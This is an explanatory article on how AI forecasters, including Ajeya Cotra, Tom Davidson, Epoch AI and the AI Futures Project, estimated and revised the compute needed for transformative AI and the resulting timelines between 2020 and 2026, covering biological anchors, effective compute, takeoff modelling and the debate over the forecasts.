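# How forecasting groups revised transformative AI compute estimates, 2023–2026

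## What the forecasters were estimating

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the term in 2016 to cover more than "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence". Many readers took it to mean something much smaller. To correct them, *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, by Luke Muehlhauser, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution was far larger than any caused by the Black Death or the two world wars.

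Forecasters cannot directly measure how far away such an AI is, but they can measure the computation used to build AI systems. A modern AI model acquires its abilities through training, which Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes as trial and error on a massive scale. The model produces an answer, and the training program compares it with the right one and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make a correct answer more likely next time. Every trial uses computing power, and larger models and longer tasks use more. So the forecasters asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, and when a developer could afford that much.

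In a 2022 summary of this approach, Epoch AI gives several reasons for basing a forecast on computation. Computation has a standard unit, unlike "data" and "algorithms". Many of the designs behind today's AI are decades old and became competitive only once researchers had enough computing power. The amount of computation in use had also grown about ten billion times since 2010. Karnofsky points out that something other than computation may still hold developers back. They also need researchers, experiments and a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter, and the last of these could prove prohibitively difficult. In that case a forecast based on computation would give too early a date, though it would give too late a date if someone found a far more efficient way to train.

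Four groups have published answers or built tools for finding them:

- Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, published the forecasts of its researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson.
- Epoch AI is a research institute that measures trends in AI and has built an economic model of automation called GATE.
- The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has revised its dates several times since.
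- Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter probabilities for future events, which the site combines into a community forecast.

### FLOP, effective compute and the compute requirement

The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. The forecasts concern the total FLOP used over a whole training run. FLOP per second is a different unit, which measures hardware speed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the most advanced AI of 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a run of 10^25 FLOP is two orders of magnitude larger.

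Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, which forecasters call algorithmic progress. Effective compute accounts for both hardware and algorithms by multiplying the physical computation in a training run by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses 2020 as the reference year and illustrates the idea by supposing that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^26 effective FLOP.

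The compute requirement is the effective compute at which a forecaster assumes a milestone becomes achievable. When the reference year is 2020, Davidson describes it as how much computation the experts of 2020 would have needed to train the AI, given roughly two to five years to experiment and design the training run. Nobody can test this, so *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gave a probability distribution instead of a single figure, based on comparisons with the human brain and with evolution.

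Effective compute is a convenient scale, but it treats every algorithmic advance as if it were extra hardware. Davidson acknowledges that in his framework AI improves because developers refine and enlarge existing methods, not because they discover a new kind of method, and that data is not a separate input. Effective compute is also hard to measure. To estimate how much computation a new algorithm saves, researchers must compare old and new methods at equal capability, and what counts as equal depends on the test they choose. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this in 2026 and called it "increasingly fraught" to treat training compute as one number that determines capability. Its forecasting website now shows by default the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, though the underlying calculation still uses effective compute.

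### From an amount of compute to a date

Suppose that the effective compute of the largest training run grows by the same factor *g* every year. If it is *E* today, it will be *E* × *g* after one year and *E* × *g*^*t* after *t* years. The milestone comes within reach when that amount equals the requirement *R*. Solving *E* × *g*^*t* = *R* for *t* gives:

years to wait = log10(requirement / present effective compute) / log10(yearly growth factor)

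The wait in years is the gap between starting and required compute, measured in orders of magnitude, divided by the number of orders of magnitude that compute grows each year. For example, if the starting point is GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP and the requirement is 10^35 FLOP, a figure invented for illustration, the gap is 12 orders of magnitude. Tenfold annual growth covers one order of magnitude a year, so the wait is 12 years.

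The growth factor is a product. Davidson multiplies software quality, the FLOP a dollar buys and the dollars a developer spends on the largest run. (Astral Codex Ten also counts the length of the run.) If in one year spending doubles, a dollar buys 1.25 times as much computation, and algorithms become four times as efficient, then effective compute grows tenfold (2 × 1.25 × 4). These figures are made up, but they show why a forecaster who is nearly right about chips and budgets can still get the date badly wrong by misjudging algorithms.

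An error in the requirement has a limited effect. Raising the requirement tenfold adds exactly one order of magnitude to the distance, so the date moves by 1/log10(*g*) years, however long the wait was to begin with. An error in the growth factor affects every order of magnitude still to cross. For the 12 orders of magnitude in the example, the formula gives:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to wait | Extra years if the requirement is ten times higher |
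|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 39.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 times | 19.9 | 1.7 |
| 10 times | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| 30 times | 8.1 | 0.7 |

Faster growth in effective compute thus makes the forecast date depend less on the compute requirement. This bears on a common criticism of Cotra's report, that her biological reference quantities were too odd and too far apart to be useful. In Epoch AI's summary, the central values of the lowest and highest quantities differ by about 13 orders of magnitude. If effective compute doubles every year, closing that gap takes about 43 years. If it grows tenfold every year, closing the gap takes about 13 years, which is still a long time.

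Growth is not constant in practice. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) allows for a slowdown as developers reach limits on chip production, investment and energy, and for a speed-up as AI takes over more AI research. A forecaster then has to add up the progress year by year until it reaches the required total. In the example, six years at one order of magnitude a year followed by growth at half that speed would lengthen the wait from 12 years to 18.

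### The milestones

"Transformative AI" is only one of the milestones whose arrival forecasters have tried to predict. The AI Futures Project uses narrower ones, most of which concern automating AI research. The table lists the milestones roughly from easiest to hardest.

| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
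| Superhuman coder (SC) | AI does the company's coding as well as its best engineers, far faster and in many copies |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI equals or beats the top human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work |
| Transformative AI (TAI) | AI has an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution |

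The exact definitions of AC and SC limit the AIs to 5% of the company's computing power. For AC, the AIs must match the output of the company's human coders working without AI. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) sets a higher bar for SC. The company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

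SAR adds what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. Using 1% of the company's computing power, a SAR must match the research taste of a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best. It must also qualify as an AC, but it need not meet the speed and numbers required of an SC, so SC and SAR will probably, but not necessarily, arrive in the order of their rows. A TED-AI could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.

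TAI fits the ranking least well because it is defined by an effect rather than an ability. An AI could in principle transform the economy while remaining worse than experts at some tasks, and an AI that beats every expert might still take years to transform it, since companies would first have to put the AI to use.

For this reason, dates for different milestones cannot be compared directly. A forecast for AC concerns an event inside one company, which the public might not notice at the time. According to Epoch AI, Cotra asked when the computation to train a "transformative model" might become attainable, which is before the model has changed anything. Davidson also distinguishes AI that can perform a task from AI that can automate it, because automation requires enough computing power to run a copy for every worker it replaces. To convert one milestone's date into another's, a forecaster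 must separately estimate the time between them, and that estimate is at least as uncertain as the dates.

Forecasters use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for different levels of capability. Davidson uses it for AI that can perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The AI Futures Project uses it in its recent charts to mean TED-AI, which has to match the top experts.

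### What can change when a forecast changes

A forecast date can change because of a new requirement, growth rate, milestone or method of setting the requirement, and often several of these change together. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland raised their estimates of how fast AI's task horizon was growing. The task horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. Both changes make the forecast date earlier, but the headline date does not show how much each contributed.

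Forecasters can revise their growth rate estimates without any news about AI. When the AI Futures Project published its new model in December 2025, it said its views had changed more because of better modelling, especially of how AI speeds up AI research, than because of new evidence.

A change of milestone is easier to miss. In the same model, the group moved its headline from SC to the less demanding AC, so comparing the two headline dates understates any delay and overstates any acceleration. The group also kept the name SAR but dropped the condition that the AI researchers be 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the company's best.

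The method of setting the requirement has changed most. Cotra and Davidson relied on comparisons with the brain. By 2025 the AI Futures Project considered AI's benchmark results better evidence, and it set the requirement by extrapolating the task horizon. In 2026 it added two alternatives, the leading AI company's revenue and coding uplift (the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers). It objected to its earlier method because nobody knows which task horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

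### Medians, modes and models

Because the inputs are uncertain, a forecast spreads probability over many years, and forecasters can summarize it as a single date in more than one way. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The mode is the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives the next six years probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15%, 10%, 8% and 7%, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over the decades after that. The mode is the third year, but the median is the sixth, when the running total first passes 50%. AI forecasts tend to have a long tail of late dates like this one, so the mode usually comes before the median.

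A forecaster can run a model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from their likely ranges and take the median result, or run it once with every input at its median. With the formula above, both methods give the same date if only one input is uncertain, but the dates can differ, sometimes by a lot, if several are.

A model's output may also differ from what its makers believe. An all-things-considered forecast is a forecaster's own set of probabilities after adjusting for what the model leaves out. Lifland's own dates for coding automation are later than his model's, mainly because the model may contain undiscovered mistakes and training data may run short. In December 2025 Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides. Epoch AI presents GATE's results as consequences of chosen assumptions, not as its own predictions.

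Newspapers have confused these numbers. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* were among those that compared the group's old mode with the new model's output at median inputs, which made the change look larger than it was. These newspapers also attributed that output to Kokotajlo, although the website was using Lifland's inputs. The group accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently reported its old medians or its new mode.

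Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in their forecast that there would be no catastrophe, no major disruption of supply chains and no deliberate slowdown by governments or companies. The AI Futures Project later admitted that it had been unclear about the slowdown assumption and that its forecasters had not all made the same one. Since its second-quarter 2026 update, it has given dates for a world in which AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

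## Ajeya Cotra's forecasts at Open Philanthropy and after

Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* mainly between May 2019 and July 2020, as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and posted it as a draft in September 2020. She says in it that the report "does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view". Her later forecasts are also her own, and she made the most recent ones after moving to METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Her forecast dates have moved earlier since 2020, though they have not always been for the same milestone.

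### The 2020 report

Cotra defined TAI as software that would raise the world economy's growth rate tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. To estimate how much compute it would require, she asked how much computation it had taken to produce a human mind. Because that can be counted in several ways, she used six reference quantities, called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it.

The lifetime anchor is the smallest and equals the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is the largest and equals the computation all our ancestors' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. The other four start from the speed of the brain, which Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith put at about 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times that speed, because engineers tend to build less efficiently than evolution,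 and then estimated how much data training it would take. For three of these, the neural network anchors, she gave the model as many parameters (adjustable internal settings) as a present-day design of that speed would have. For the genome anchor, she gave it only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

The table lists the weights that Epoch AI reports alongside Cotra's median requirements. The last two columns show how fast she expected better algorithms to reduce each requirement and the largest total reduction she allowed.

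| Anchor | Weight | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Time to halve | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10^28 | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10^31 | 3 years | 100 times |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10^33 | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10^34 | 2 years | 1,000 times |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10^38 | 2 years | 10,000 times |
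| Evolution | 10% | 10^41 | 2 years | 100,000 times |

Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The cumulative weight, starting from the lowest anchor, passes 50% within the medium-horizon anchor, so the median of the combined distribution is very roughly 10^35 FLOP, about a trillion times the compute used to train GPT-3.

In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Cotra called the weights the most subjective part. When she tried equal weights, the median hardly moved, but the chance of TAI within five or ten years changed considerably. She had given the lifetime anchor less weight because AI models had always needed far more practice than people to learn a task. She also gave less weight to any path that implied a very low price, reasoning that if a million dollars were enough to train a transformative model, somebody would already have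 done it.

To turn the requirement into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The result was a probability of about 8% before 2030, 15% by 2036, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

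### What "horizon length" meant

For the neural network anchors, Cotra calculated the requirement as a product:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × horizon length × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, such as three or four words of text. The horizon length is how long the model must act before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. A language model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once. In her interview, Cotra contrasted this with a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, and with evolution, where an animal lives for years before it is clear whether it has reproduced. Each prediction, game or lifetime counts as one data point, but some take far more computation than others.

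If a model performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and needs 2.2 × 10^13 data points (about Cotra's median), training it with a horizon of 32 subjective seconds takes about 7 × 10^30 FLOP, close to the median of her short-horizon anchor. A horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much compute. Cotra's short horizons ran from one second to about 17 minutes of subjective time, her medium ones from there to 12 days, and her long ones from 12 days to 32 years. She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

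"Horizon" now usually refers to the task horizon, which describes a finished model and which METR calls the "time horizon". Cotra's horizon length is a property of the training. Scott Alexander confuses the two in Astral Codex Ten when he argues that METR's results rule out an anchor with a horizon of seconds because AI can already do tasks of that length. This does not follow, since a model can learn from quick feedback and then do long tasks. Cotra expected this, and one of her examples was a customer-service model that would learn mostly by predicting the next word and then handle calls lasting several minutes.

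### The estimate of algorithmic progress

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component. She relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, stopping each when it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, equivalent to a halving every 16 months.

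Cotra thought this would overstate progress towards TAI. Large groups of researchers had been competing directly on image classification, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. Such a model might also depend on several separate advances, such as in vision, language and movement. She therefore lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, and said many readers would want to change her figures.

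Her halving times imply that algorithms become 1.2 to 1.4 times as efficient each year. Researchers later measured a yearly gain of about three times for leading AI models. Without her adjustment, the image classifier study would have given 1.7 times, closing about a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Most of the error therefore came from the evidence available to her rather than her caution. Alexander argues that the study's figure was low because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few savings left to find, while researchers at the frontier still had plenty.

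### The August 2022 update

In August 2022 Cotra published new personal probabilities. She now gave TAI a 35% chance of arriving by 2036, up from 15%.

| Probability of TAI | Date in 2020 | Date in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

The reason she ranked highest was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model doing nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI researchers would soon develop the remaining capabilities. If people needed ten years to develop an AI scientist, and AI sped up their work tenfold, they would need only one year. This reduced her estimate of the compute required, since a model that does one kind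 of work can be smaller and can learn from quicker feedback. One reader objected that AI research was limited more by computing power than by labour, so automating the labour might speed it up by much less than tenfold.

Cotra also moved weight towards short training horizons, which again lowered her estimate of the compute required. She had previously thought that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. Training that ability would require each data point to be a whole course of learning, lasting hours or more. She had seen little evidence that developers could do this without a lot of compute, but she no longer thought the first transformative models would need the ability. Coding offers a vast supply of examples and quick feedback. She therefore put significant weight on the possibility that enlarging language models to about the size of the brain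 would be enough, with a horizon of one subjective second instead of the short-horizon anchor's average of 32.

Cotra's other changes did not affect the compute requirement. In 2020 she had extended past trends in chips, algorithms and spending without thinking much about what drove them. She now expected profitable AI products to attract more research money, and AI to do some of the research, so she raised her growth rates. She also found that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed. Correcting this raised her starting point by the equivalent of about eight years of hardware progress at her assumed pace.

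Faster observed progress played a smaller part than one might expect. AI had done better than forecasters predicted on several benchmarks, and Cotra took this as evidence for earlier dates but was unsure how much weight to give it. Her method gave her little to compare these results with, because one cannot tell from an estimate of brain computation how well a model of a given size should write code. She had also assumed an 80% chance that larger versions of 2020's techniques would eventually work. They kept improving over the next two years, which made her modestly more confident of that.

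Some evidence pointed to later dates. Companies had been slower to turn language models into products than Cotra expected. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had also found that training data should grow in proportion to a model's parameters, whereas Cotra had assumed that it grows with the parameters to the power of 0.8. A model ten times larger needs about six times as much data under her old assumption and ten times as much under the new one, so the compute requirement rises. Readers found this odd, because Chinchilla had shown developers how to train better models with the same computation. Cotra replied that she sets the model's size by comparison with the brain and then works out how much data it needs. Her answer is consistent, but it shows how heavily the forecast relied on the brain comparison, because a more efficient way to train models counted as a reason for delay.

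Readers also questioned the shape of the new distribution, which implied a nearly 4% chance of transformative AI each year between 2036 and 2040, then only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra defended some drop, arguing that spending on training runs could not keep rising so fast once it reached tens of billions of dollars. She conceded that a 10% chance by 2026 looked a bit high and said she was tempted to move that date to 2027 or 2028.

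Cotra attributed most of the revision to further thought and conversation, and less to events. She also described pressures on her judgement in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier work look bad, which favoured small changes. But most of her friends expected TAI soon, and for two years people had constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

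### Her statements from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 Cotra took part in a published discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. They estimated how many years it would take before AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median was four years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40. Cotra's median corresponds to about 2036, though the milestone was not TAI.

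In a later exchange with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, she gave a 25% chance of reaching his milestone by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. Her 2020 model had given about 5% by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031–32, so her probabilities had risen roughly fivefold. That figure may be too high because Greenblatt's milestone was considerably weaker than TAI, a difference one participant thought was worth about two years. It may also be too low because the 2020 figures were only for when a developer could afford the training.

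Cotra published her predictions for 2026 on 14 January 2026, after Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving. She began by grading her predictions for 2025. She had overestimated AI's scores on almost every benchmark and badly underestimated the revenue of leading AI companies, expecting it to reach about $17 billion a year when it reached $30.5 billion. She predicted $110 billion for December 2026.

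Cotra's median forecast was that the longest task horizon at a 50% success rate would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The record when she made the forecast was just under five hours. She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its whole technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She gave a 5% chance of an AI that outperforms the top human experts in every field.

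Within weeks, Cotra thought the software forecast was "much too conservative". In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), which the Effective Altruism Forum reposted on 5 March, she wrote that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached an estimated time horizon of 12 hours. She did not take that number literally, because METR had few tasks that long and the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. But the model had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time, with ten months of the year left. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

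Part of Cotra's argument is that long tasks are often easier to divide than short ones. Several people can usefully split a month's work on an online shop, but not an hour of debugging. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, AI agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might manage projects of almost any size by sharing out the work. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since planning the division might itself take months, but it is still a reason why task horizons could grow faster than any past trend implies.

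She left her 10% forecast for automated AI research unchanged. Other forecasters had told her in January that it was a bit high, but the new results made her comfortable with it again. She still thought AI was worse than human researchers at judgement and creativity, and considered automation much more likely within three to five years than in 2026. But she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled out automation in 2026.

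### One bad parameter, or a bad method?

Alexander thinks Cotra built a sound model but one wrong number, the rate of algorithmic progress, spoiled its forecast. Her estimates of spending and chip prices were close, and AI did improve mainly through larger training runs, as she assumed. He argues that the strangest anchors barely affect the median because the very high and very low ones cancel out. When another analyst put measured growth rates into Davidson's successor to her model, the date for AGI moved to about 2030.

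It is less clear that one correction would have fixed Cotra's own model, because she also capped the total gain from algorithms, at a thousandfold for the medium-horizon anchor. Taken at face value, a halving every two years reaches that cap by about 2040, so a faster rate would have little effect on dates after that unless she also raised the cap. A date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now believe, but it doesn't show that the anchors were right, because TAI has not arrived and nobody knows what it requires.

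A commenter on Alexander's essay suggested that social pressure had largely settled Cotra's forecast in advance, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. Alexander answered that she had little room to choose, because Hernandez and Brown's was practically the only suitable study. The commenter pointed to the 2022 update, in which Cotra brought her median forward by ten years without simply raising that parameter. The update shows that she had room to choose, but not why she chose as she did. Some of the social pressures she listed pushed towards early dates and others towards late ones.

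Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejects the anchors altogether. In the discussion of his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he summed up his earlier answer to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". Another critic argued similarly that most of the computation in the evolution anchor comes from creatures about as complex as nematode worms, which seems to have no bearing on how hard it is to build an AI. Averaging several estimates cancels out random errors, but it doesn't help if the estimates are unrelated to the answer.

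Cotra had addressed a version of this objection in her 2021 interview. She said the usual alternative was to judge how impressive AI had become and extrapolate, but people could not agree on what to measure. Some thought AI had automated 0.1% of jobs and was a thousand years away, while others thought it had mastered vision and language and was only a couple of years away. The anchors at least gave them something to measure, and left her uncertain between about 10 and 80 years. This is a fair defence of using the brain as a rough guide, but a weaker defence of the horizon lengths, which cover nine orders of magnitude and which she had no way to measure.

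Kokotajlo's experience is some evidence that the framework was useful even to people who rejected its numbers. He replaced each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with the value he thought correct and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky replied that a method which can produce either 2030 or 2050 only makes the user's intuition look more rigorous. Kokotajlo agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, but said that the model had changed his.

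### What Open Philanthropy believed

Yudkowsky's post was mainly about Open Philanthropy, which he accused of letting long timelines and low estimates of the danger determine its funding. He gave Cotra's report as the prime example. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that her views were representative and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to reflect them. He asked for evidence that people with shorter timelines had held real power over grants before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

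Replies on LessWrong disputed his account. One respondent said that many staff had median timelines of less than 30 years, and had the impression that most of the organisation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk. Someone who had helped to build Davidson's model, which gave earlier dates than Cotra's, said its basic version existed by December 2021. Another respondent recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to the organisation took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality because they feared drawing others into AI development. If so, the public record would make Open Philanthropy's timelines look longer than they were. All of these replies rely on recollection rather than a breakdown of grants.

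Yudkowsky had also blamed researchers in Oxford. The philosopher Toby Ord answered on the Effective Altruism Forum with the results of an exercise he had run in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight participants gave median dates for AGI of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

Cotra's report also looks less conservative beside other forecasts of its time. She predicted in 2020 that a training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. According to one of the LessWrong replies, a group of superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) predicted in 2022 that the largest run of 2024 would cost $35 million. Yudkowsky accepted that the staff had made an earnest effort, but said they had not recognised how hard it is to keep beliefs about timelines from drifting towards what funders and friends find acceptable.

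## Tom Davidson's takeoff model and its rerun with measured growth rates

Cotra's 2020 model did not account for AI speeding up its own development. Tom Davidson added this effect in June 2023 with his Full Takeoff Model, in which AI that can do some of the world's work speeds up the development of AI that can do all of it. Davidson mainly wanted to estimate how long this transition, the takeoff, would take, but the model also gives a date for AGI.

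Epoch AI programmed the model and built a website where anyone can change its inputs. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced the website. In 2025 the analyst John Crox entered a lower compute requirement and growth rates that Epoch AI had measured, and the model's forecast date moved from about 2040 to about 2030.

### The requirement and the gap

Davidson's central estimate is that training AGI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is about ten times Cotra's median for TAI, because he assumed AGI would be harder to train. He then asked how much compute would be enough to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year. Davidson reckons that AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

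He calls the distance between the 20% and 100% levels the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, which puts the 20% level at 10^32 FLOP, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence is thin and inconsistent. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, making it about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about two. If AI can learn the hardest tasks only through Cotra's long training horizons, the gap is more than five.

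### How partial automation speeds up the rest

At each small time step, the simulation converts the effective compute of the largest training run into the share of tasks that AI can automate. That share determines how fast algorithms and chips improve and how fast spending grows, and these changes set the effective compute for the next step.

Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in a field of research. The researchers can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the field's output. Output may rise further if many more copies of the AI work on its half than people did before. Under Davidson's central assumption, automating a share *x* of the tasks multiplies output by between 1/(1 − *x*) and 1/(1 − *x*)^3. Automating 20% gives a factor of 1.25 to 2, and automating half gives 2 to 8. There is an upper limit because the tasks left to people slow down the rest. Davidson also allows for shortages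 of machinery in chip research and of computing power for experiments in software research.

Investment rises as well. Davidson assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to AI's potential once it can readily automate about 6% of tasks. The share of the world's computation used for the largest training run then triples each year until it reaches a cap, and total spending on computation doubles about every three years. AI also makes the economy grow faster, so there is more money to spend.

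The simulated takeoff lasts about 12 years with human investment alone and about five years with automation. Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs, and the median takeoff lasted about three years.

If the requirement for AGI stays at 10^36 FLOP, a wider gap brings AGI sooner, even though the takeoff itself lasts longer. Widening the gap from four orders of magnitude to six would put the 20% level at 10^30 FLOP, so AI would start to help with research much earlier.

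### Why sources give both 2040 and 2043

Davidson published several dates for the year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks.

| Setting | Date |
|---|---|
| Single run, requirement 10^33 FLOP, gap of 3 orders of magnitude | 2038 |
| Single run, requirement 10^36 FLOP, gap of 4 (his best guess) | 2044 |
| Single run, requirement 10^39 FLOP, gap of 6 | 2050 |
| Median of random runs, with Cotra's distribution of requirements | 2043 |
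| Median of random runs, with requirements centred on 10^31 FLOP | 2033 |

The 2043 date is thus the median of the random runs. The AI Futures Project gives 2040 for the settings Davidson chose, and Crox gives about 2040 for the website's original settings. No row of the table matches that date, but Davidson says his best-guess date comes about five years earlier if developers can make up for less training by running the finished AI for longer. That would move the date from 2044 to 2039, so 2040 probably comes from the single best-guess run with this option included.

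Davidson calculated that by the time anyone could train AGI, there would be enough computing power to run about ten trillion copies of it. He therefore included the possibility that developers could get the same work from a weaker AI by running it for much longer. OpenAI had already found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger.

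Even without this option, the 2043 median is ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Cotra's model, although both use the same distribution of requirements. Davidson attributes about six of those years to help from AI and about two to faster growth in spending. The random runs gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2030, so later forecasts that put AGI around 2030 were within his range but well before his median.

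Davidson followed Cotra in assuming that the efficiency of algorithms for reaching AGI would double every 2.5 years, an assumption that later proved very important. Most measurements in particular fields suggested faster progress, with efficiency doubling every one to two years. Davidson noted that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years.

### What the growth rates turned out to be

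Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) compares the website's original settings with Epoch AI's measurements. The table combines those figures with the ones Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten, took from Crox's work. All are yearly multiples.

| Quantity | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.9 | 2.5 to 2.6 |
| Computation per dollar | about 1.3 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
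| Length of the training run | no growth | 1.0 to 1.3 |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute, according to Alexander | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| Effective compute, according to Crox | 2.5 | about 12 |

The 1.9 for spending is the product of three of the website's settings: growth in the world economy, in the share of it spent on computation, and in the share of computation used for training. The measured range for run length is the growth in physical computation left over after accounting for spending and prices. It is uncertain because Alexander puts the growth in physical computation at 3.6 times a year, while Epoch AI's headline figure is 4.6.

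The two forecast totals differ partly because Davidson's growth rate changes over time. In his simplified calculation, growth in effective compute is about fivefold a year just after the "wake-up" and later slows to about 2.5-fold, so any single growth rate is an average over some period.

Alexander's totals show how much the growth rate matters. Crossing 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the distance from GPT-3 to Cotra's median requirement, takes:

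12 / log10(3.6) = 21.6 years at the forecast rate

12 / log10(10.7) = 11.7 years at the measured rate

Counting from 2020, the date moves from about 2042 to about 2032, although the requirement has not changed. Most of the difference comes from algorithms. If the forecasters had been right about algorithms and made the same errors elsewhere, effective compute would have grown by a factor of 8.3 a year and the date would have been about 2033.

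### Where the 2030 date came from

Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's growth rates, but Crox's own account shows that they did only part of the work.

| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Changing only the growth rates brought the date forward by five or six years, less than in the simple formula. The model already assumed that investment and automation would speed up progress in the 2030s, so faster growth before then made less difference. It also caps the share of the world's computation that one training run can use, which limits how long rapid growth can last.

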